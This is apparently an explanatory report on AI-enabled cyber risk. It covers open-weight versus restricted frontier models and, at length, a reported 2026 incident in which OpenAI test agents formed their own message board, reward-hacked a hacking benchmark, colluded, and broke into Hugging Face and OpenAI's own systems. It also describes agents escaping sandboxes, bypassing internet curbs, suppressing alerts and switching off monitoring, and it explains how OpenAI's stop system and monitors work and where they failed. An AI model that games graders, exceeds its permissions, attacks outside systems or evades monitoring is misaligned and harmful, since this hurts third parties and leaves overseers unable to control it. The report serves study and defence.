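Running the best models takes a lot of equipment, though. A Mozilla report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, compared models on a general index of ability. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. Kimi K3, a leading model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, more than many laptops can store. A criminal can rent access from a company that hosts the model, but that company can monitor the requests and close the account.

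Some attackers get around this by using their victims' computers. In September 2026, Google reported that UNC6508, a group it suspects of spying for China, had probably run AI models in cloud systems it had broken into. The group had previously targeted medical, academic and military research organisations in North America, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026). Techzine reports that the models were open-weight and that the group used them to avoid the monitoring on commercial APIs. Guan and colleagues tested the same idea with their worm, but UNC6508 appears to have used it in real break-ins. The owner of the computers can still stop the model by removing the intruder.

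Keeping a model's files secret does not fully protect its abilities either. In *distillation*, someone sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model can learn some of the original's skills without its safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw companies and researchers attempting this with Gemini in 2025, but did not see any of the state hacking groups it follows doing so. One attempt involved more than 100,000 prompts, and by September 2026 some involved more than 100 million, according to Techzine.

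### Limiting who gets the strongest models

Many AI companies have safety policies that set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company promises extra precautions. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release.

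On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the threshold. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public. The threshold allowed this only with stronger safeguards, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had put in place. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided when the safeguards were good enough, so the policy depends heavily on the company's own judgement.

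Anthropic took a stricter approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, it gave access only to a group of organisations called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses first. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, contrasts this with OpenAI's plan to offer special models to vetted American government bodies, down to local offices. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued that defenders outside the biggest and richest companies needed access too. A small hospital or water company may be just as attractive to an attacker, and is less likely to have its own security experts.

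OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. Individuals prove their identity, and companies apply for their teams. Those who also show that they work in security can ask for models that refuse less. By April, OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). OpenAI may restrict these models for customers who don't want it to keep records of their requests, because without records it would have little chance of noticing misuse.

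OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved partners, was meant to be more permissive with security work than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much more capable (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*, 2026). An attacker who gets around the public model's safeguards could therefore get much of the same help. This method does not work on Mythos for someone without access, because they cannot send the model any requests. An attacker who takes over an approved user's account could get past either restriction.

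It is hard to measure how many attacks either approach has prevented. Mythos does not appear in Anthropic's September 2026 report, as one would expect if the restrictions were working, but the report covers only selected cases and so does not rule out misuse of Mythos in others.

One company's restraint also has limited effect unless its rivals hold back too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and the two models scored similarly on a cybersecurity index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

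### The cost to security workers

Safeguards also hinder people who defend computers, because penetration testers have to write exploits and analysts have to take malware apart. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as an attack.

Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious. A filter that blocks 91.5% of these and 1% of the rest would block about 92 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, or roughly eleven legitimate requests for each malicious one. Checking users' identities could improve that ratio, because the company could relax the filter for people it has reason to trust.

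In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe the problem as it affects their security company, Hacktron. They find a model that quietly does worse at security work more troublesome than one that refuses outright, because they cannot tell why the results have changed. They say an older version sometimes does better than its replacement. A tester relying on the weaker model could miss a serious flaw and tell a customer that the software is safe.

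Hacktron therefore tested whether it could rely on open-weight models instead. It ran eight models in the same software and had them look for 15 flaws that the makers of a small web application had already fixed. The company concluded that the open-weight models were still behind the best commercial ones, but not by much. Hacktron sells AI security testing and has an interest in a cheap, dependable supply of models, but its complaint is plausible. Safeguards that are too strict can lead legitimate users to switch to models with hardly any.

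### Should capable models be open?

Open-weight models have advantages. AISI points out that an organisation can run one without sending private data to an AI company, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change without warning. Some safety research, including AISI's own, also requires access to a model's files. Open-weight models can be much cheaper too. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

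But AISI also warns that releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a permanent risk, because the maker cannot monitor its use, improve its safeguards or withdraw it later. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's files to finish its safety work. The delay gave defenders more time.

The dispute partly depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate:

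| Model | Access to the files | Score on Epoch's cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Closed | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 171 |

GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored between closed models from March and April, which were six to seven months old by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The October figure does not necessarily mean the gap had grown since July, because AISI used different tests and compared the models' release dates, whereas Epoch counted back from the time of its estimate.

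Supporters of restricted release see the gap as time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls it a "defender's window", in which defenders can use the strongest models to repair software before attackers get similar ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues instead that there is little point in debating who should have Mythos when free models are catching up so quickly. But a temporary restriction can still be useful, because six months is long enough to repair a lot of software, provided that people install the patches.

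Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before users can install the updated version. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used these repairs to identify the flaws and build working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a controlled test and put the number of Firefox users at more than 200 million.

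The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that people exaggerate the danger. In early autumn 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had changed more than a month after its release. He expected more attacks, but not a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

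By the time Lambert wrote that second article, at the end of October, a wave of serious software flaws had become public and reports of hacking had increased. He mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and said "fine" might be the wrong word for such an expensive and difficult period. It is unclear how much of the trouble open-weight models caused.

The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are also weaker evidence than he suggested. The model scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, so it may not have been a fair substitute. Criminals may also need more than a month to build a new model into their tools. The lack of a disaster counts against the most alarming predictions about GLM-5.3, but we can infer much less from it about what would happen if somebody released a model as capable as Astra.

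## Have AI agents broken into systems nobody told them to attack?

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. The best-documented case is the July breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. No criminal was involved. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

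Most of the detail comes from reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, which a longer technical report describes in full. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Its researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, but relied heavily on AI to analyse them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

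### A message board nobody planned

The trouble began during training, two months before the breach. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which was impossible because it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. It failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own.

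OpenAI had not given these agents a way to communicate. By 26 May some had also used the server to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Another warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. The security team found that the agents had gained administrator control, so it took the server offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

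### From a test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in the way the task required.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards to test what the models could do. Most of the agents behind the breach used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

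On 8 July an agent with an impossible task improvised a new message board and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They kept going because they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. Groups of dozens or hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive the scorer. One agent coordinated much of this work and, while active, handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

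The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details already exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used zero-days to run commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first server process, they had administrator-level access in several parts of the network. They eventually ran commands on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

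Many agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run a command on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The prompt-worm experiments had shown that text from one agent could steer another, but in this case no attacker had written the text.

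Some agents left the message board after realising that the others were hacking, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI says the agents chose Hugging Face mainly to look up solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the later stages better, because OpenAI found that many agents kept attacking for days after they had the right answer. OpenAI had never included the check the agents expected, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

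### How the companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a monitoring system using language models flagged the attack, and that the company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer checking whether the attack had affected its own data.

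By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research computers, and unusual activity set off an alarm. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

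OpenAI stopped the active tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reports that everything using the research model's family had been shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. The Toronto researchers had similarly overlooked a copy of their worm. OpenAI had far more resources than they did, and the agents' models were running on computers it controlled, but it still took more than a week to find them all.

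The damage to Hugging Face's customers appears to have been limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name at the time.

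### Rewards for cheating

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This can lead to *reward hacking*, where the model gets the score without doing the task as intended.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took administrator control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded.

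A simple model shows why impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a task pays one point for apparent success and nothing for failure. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p. A cheat produces the right answer with probability q, and the grader catches a fraction d of successful cheats and gives them no points. Cheating earns more on average if

q(1 − d) > p

For an impossible task p is zero, so cheating has a higher expected score than honest work unless it never works or the grader catches every case. If one in five attempts to cheat works and the grader catches 90% of the successful ones, cheating scores an average of 0.02 points, which is more than the zero an honest agent gets.

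One solution is to award points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In this example, an award above 0.02 points would make honesty the better choice. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that do this. However, the grader has to identify impossible tasks correctly, or agents could earn points by giving up on difficult ones.

OpenAI found that attempts to probe computer systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company says the training rewards may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. This is a reasonable conclusion, but the trend alone cannot prove it.

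Opportunity also mattered. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its customers made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, and a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one.

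### Incidents at other organisations

According to a lawsuit by the state of California, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by 16 November but had told investigators about more than 80. The larger figure includes agents that only reached the internet when they should not have, so it is not a count of successful attacks. It also depends on how OpenAI defines an incident.

In one of the more serious cases, OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face breach. California makes the allegation in a lawsuit covered by IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The lawsuit also mentions incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI's spokesperson said in October that the company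 had notified the organisations affected.

Anthropic has also disclosed that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its safety guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a training pause like the one OpenAI had just announced.

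Some of Anthropic's cases resembled the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to a METR statement reported by The Decoder. METR had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions.

A model Meta was developing reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The model got access through this mistake rather than by defeating a barrier, so the incident is weaker evidence that it could escape from a properly closed test. It still shows that the model may attack an outside system if it can reach one. Controlling the model also depended on the competence of the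 company Meta had hired to test it.

The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This rate is useful because most companies publish only notable incidents, without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. But the rate depends heavily on the tasks and on what the agents are allowed to do, so 8% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

### An automatic stop that failed

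OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks to improve security. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

On 20 September, another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training. It had to answer a question about the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), its search tool returned nothing useful. The agent guessed that the question came from a published test and looked for the answer in the stored copy. It then found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.

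The agent first tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked for further ways to use the internet. Nobody had told the agent to look for wider access, though it was apparently doing so to answer the original question.

Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times needed to work out when the 30-minute limit would have expired.

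| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first reply from outside |
| 10:02 | Monitoring raises its highest-level alert |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer sees the alert |
| 10:32 | Thirty minutes have passed since the alert |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

Detection had worked well, but OpenAI failed to act on it promptly. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were then unsure whether to stop it. They took about two and a half hours to do so, roughly five times as long as the new rule allowed.

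OpenAI called the incident much less severe than earlier ones, which is fair because the agent did not break into the chatbot's systems. But it happened after the company had strengthened its security, and the training system had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. Removing rewards for cheating may therefore reduce such behaviour without preventing every case.

OpenAI stopped the affected run permanently. It also paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October without a live internet connection.

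### The 35-second halt

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research agents. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has its own identification number. When an agent requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If somebody has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request.

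Like cancelling a criminal's API key, this works because an agent cannot choose its next step without the model. OpenAI therefore does not have to find every program the agent is using. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests. The Insider reported that this protection already covered research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest.

The maximum delay of 35 seconds exists because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking each one afresh. The Hugging Face attack gives a rough idea of how much an agent could do in that time. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. That is one action every 22 seconds on average. The number of actions before a stop takes effect is

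actions before the stop = actions per second × delay in seconds

At that average rate, the agents would take one or two more actions in 35 seconds, compared with about 400 in the two and a half hours that staff took on 20 September. The number could be much higher during a busy period, because hundreds of agents were working at once.

But the 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring system orders the stop, and in September most of the delay came before that order. The Insider says a monitoring model can now order a stop itself, which would avoid the confusion if it works as intended. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

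The monitoring also has to be reliable, because being able to stop an agent quickly doesn't help if nobody notices it. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to California's lawsuit, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Control Room also cannot undo what an agent has already done. During the July attack, the agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Cutting off the model would have stopped the agents from writing more commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to remove the program.

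OpenAI concluded from the July breach that sandboxes alone could not contain its strongest models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes combining sandboxes with monitoring, safeguards that can block the models, and efforts to improve their behaviour.

### Malware without a criminal, or a badly run test?

The agents at Hugging Face did many of the things that malware does. They used exposed login details, exploited zero-days, gained administrator control and set up a way to send commands to the servers. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing personally on Planned Obsolescence, agreed and suggested that it might be the last warning. On this view, the incident is alarming because a harmless goal, passing a test, led to an attack that no person had planned.

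Critics of OpenAI focus more on the conditions it created. It asked models to hack, reduced their safeguards, gave some of them impossible tasks and let the test continue after an alarm. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, rejected the idea of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Dubach similarly argues for separating what the models did from what the systems around them allowed.

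The bad test gave the agents the opportunity, but it doesn't explain why they took it. The first agent that tried to get around the restrictions in May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one in September was looking up a blogger, so neither was taking a hacking test. Agents given ordinary work may therefore do the same if a task is difficult enough and they can find a way out.

There is less evidence that the agents had any lasting aim of their own. METR found that the attack wound down after many of their test runs ended on 12 July. The agents were trying to get a better score, and the models stayed on computers that OpenAI could switch off. This differs from the experiments in which researchers instructed agents to copy themselves, and such an attack is much easier to stop than a worm with its own model on every machine.

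Whether the breach was a loss of control depends on the definition. The breach does not meet the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control within weeks. But OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents while they were attacking another company, so the breach fits the European Union's broader definition. The distinction made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which had to deal with a serious break-in whether or not anyone had intended it.

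### California and the European Union respond

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to NPR, the state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its products and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

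OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the detailed reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The reply is partly convincing, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, and a company that investigates thoroughly will probably find more of them. But it does not explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alarm in June.

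The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count the violations differently, but a penalty of that size would hardly affect OpenAI. California's other demands matter more. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

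Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company is still testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption excludes such tests. If they are right, the Act might not apply to a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

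A New York City bill has a similar gap. It would require an off switch in every AI system sold in the city, with a $25,000 fine per violation. Infobae reports that the bill's sponsor wants the fine to apply to every agent in a group, which would come to $17.5 million for 700 agents. But OpenAI was not selling the research model and already had ways to stop it.

OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). METR will look at the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. The agreement gives outsiders a chance to find problems while a model is still in training, whereas in July they could examine the agents' records only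 after the attack.

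## What can stop or slow AI-driven malware?

Each kind of AI-driven malware depends on something that defenders can take away. The table lists the main things malware may need. Few programs need all of them, so no single defence stops every kind.

| What the malware needs | Defence | What the defence leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Install the patch | Zero-days, and malware that logs in with stolen or default passwords |
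| A password or login key | Cancel or change it | Worms that need only a flaw, such as Slammer |
| A path to the next machine | Divide the network and block unnecessary connections | Malware that arrives on a USB stick or in a software package, such as Stuxnet and Shai-Hulud |
| Computing power to run a model | Watch for unusual use of GPUs | Malware that calls an online model or uses none |
| An online model | The provider cancels the key or closes the account | Malware that uses an open-weight model, and ordinary malware written with AI help |
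| A command server | Seize or block the server | Worms that spread without orders, such as the Toronto worm |

### Taking away what the malware needs

Cancelling a stolen login helps most when done quickly. In one theft of AI access described by Help Net Security, a network of hijacked computers sent a language model millions of requests in about 24 hours before anyone cancelled the login. But it can be safer to disconnect the infected computer first, as with the Mini Shai-Hulud malware, which deleted the victim's files if the victim cancelled the stolen key.

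Dividing a network reduces the number of machines a worm can reach from any one victim. If each of n machines can contact all the others, the number of possible routes is

n(n − 1)

The 33 machines in FakeCorp, the Toronto researchers' test network, have 33 × 32 = 1,056 routes between them. Three separate groups of 11 would have only 3 × 11 × 10 = 330, and a worm that entered one group could reach ten other machines instead of 32. Real groups are never completely separate, because everybody needs the email server. Guan and colleagues therefore also recommend *zero trust*, in which a machine checks the identity and permissions behind every request, including those from inside the network.

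The barriers must also be somewhere the malware cannot change them. A worm with administrator control of a computer can switch off the firewall running on it, much as the Toronto worm deleted some of its own safety checks. A block in separate network equipment is harder to remove.

Watching for unusual GPU use is a newer idea, listed among the defences in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. It should work well in an office whose one powerful GPU is normally idle at night, and less well at an AI company where every GPU is always busy. Guan and colleagues point out that a worm with administrator control could be designed to hide its GPU use. But copies on weaker machines would still have to query a machine with a GPU, and a printer that keeps contacting an AI server is suspicious even if the server looks normal.

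These measures also make attacks more expensive. Google considers the cost of good models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

Cleaning infected machines one at a time is much less effective, because any surviving copy of the malware can reinfect them. Defenders would have to isolate all the infected machines before returning any of them to the network.

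### Recognising malware by its code or its behaviour

Antivirus programs traditionally look for a *signature*, a piece of code or another feature that identifies known malware. Checking for signatures is fast and causes few false alarms, but somebody has to find and analyse the malware first. It also works badly if the code keeps changing, which is why PROMPTFLUX and GTG-20006's agents rewrote code.

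*Behavioural detection* looks at what a program does. If a program opens thousands of family photos and replaces each with an encrypted copy, it is behaving like ransomware, whoever or whatever wrote its code. The Toronto worm wrote a new exploit for each victim but still behaved in recognisable ways. Guan and colleagues found that it regularly contacted other machines through unusual network channels, added its own login keys to them and tried the same passwords on one machine after another.

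But harmless programs can behave in similar ways. Backup software reads and encrypts thousands of files, and an administrator's tools may log in to every computer in a building. A future worm could also use its model to imitate normal traffic or delete records of its actions.

Defenders can make this harder by immediately copying each machine's records to a separate computer. They can also leave fake passwords where only an intruder would look, so that trying to use one sets off an alarm. TechTarget's experts recommend both. Fake passwords would probably have worked well against the Toronto worm, because its copies shared the passwords they found.

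### Why no detector can be perfect

The American computer scientist Fred Cohen showed in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984) that no program can correctly recognise every virus. His argument starts by assuming the opposite:

1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. It can examine any program and always say correctly whether that program will spread.
2. Somebody writes a program that contains the detector and uses it to examine itself.
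3. If the detector answers "this will spread", the program stops. If the detector answers "this will not spread", the program spreads.
4. The detector is wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect.

Cohen's proof also applies to AI detectors, because a language model running on a computer is a program. But he proved only that a detector must be wrong about some possible programs, not that it must miss much of the malware people actually write. A detector can also block any program it cannot clearly classify, though this will block some harmless ones. Some organisations allow only programs on an approved list.

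Detection can end an outbreak even if it misses many infections. Let R be the average number of further machines that each infected machine would infect if nobody intervened. If defenders catch a fraction d of infected machines before they infect any others, the average falls to R(1 − d). The outbreak shrinks if

R(1 − d) < 1, which means d > 1 − 1/R

If R is 2, defenders have to catch more than half of the infected machines in time, and if R is 4, more than three-quarters. The same calculation gives the share of a population that must be immune to stop a disease.

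This is less reassuring for a victim who has only one important secret, because one missed infection may be enough to lose it. The value of d can also fall as attackers learn what sets off the alarms.

### Can defenders patch their way out?

Page's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) gives the most pessimistic view of the Toronto worm in its title, but adds that not all experts think people should panic. The argument for this view has three parts.

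The worm can try another way in. Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* explains that if somebody repairs the flaw the worm used, it can attack the same computer through a different one. Suppose a machine has three weaknesses and the worm has a 50% chance of exploiting each. Its chance of getting in is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Repairing one weakness lowers this only to 75%.

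A company that installs every update will also still have many weaknesses that no patch fixes, such as default passwords and careless settings. When Guan and colleagues averaged the results by machine, the worm succeeded in 55% of its attempts on these more general weaknesses and 52% of its attempts to exploit publicly listed software flaws.

Finally, defenders may have too little time to install patches. WannaCry's victims had about two months, but the Toronto worm could use published information about flaws that were only weeks old. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that a patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*.

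Critics reply that the test network was unusually weak. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that real networks are "messy", and that their mix of old systems and security tools would make it harder for a worm to spread. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security argued that "all the boring controls", such as removing default passwords and keeping a list of every device, still work. Both men work for companies that sell security, but Wilkes advised against spending money on products marketed as protection against AI malware, which makes his view more credible.

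Because the weaknesses were planted, the experiment does not show that the worm could have broken into a properly secured computer, which supports the critics on this point. In the example above, repairing all three weaknesses would reduce the worm's chance to zero unless it found a fourth.

Patching alone is therefore not enough, as the title says, but it is still worth doing because each repair removes a route and may force the worm to spend longer on a machine. The Toronto worm also spread slowly enough for people to respond if somebody noticed it. Wilkes recommends blocking access to a new flaw within hours, for example by switching off the affected feature, and installing the patch within days.

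### More flaws and faster attacks

Defenders have far more flaws to deal with than they did a year ago. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined the figures up to August. The number of newly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which also gives the figures for flaws that attackers used:

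| | All of 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited | 127 (about 11 a month) | 141 (about 18 a month) |
| Exploited flaws that Google rated high risk | 28 (about 2 a month) | 75 (about 9 a month) |
| Average number of zero-days exploited | 8 a month | 11 a month |

August raised the monthly average for zero-days, because attackers exploited 22 that month. An average of 11 over eight months means about 88 in total. Without August, that leaves 66 in seven months, or about nine a month, which is only slightly above the 2025 average. The August spike may be the start of a trend or just chance. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, more than the 78 in 2024 but fewer than the 100 in 2023.

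Google mainly blames the rapid exploitation of dangerous flaws that are already public, rather than a surge in zero-days, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. It says only that AI may be helping attackers to turn patches and public reports into exploits. This can leave defenders little time to respond. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes an attack on hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. A campaign that probably used a language model was under way four days after the flaws became public.

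Other figures suggest that early attacks have not increased. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, uses a different list from Google's and stopped counting before August, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

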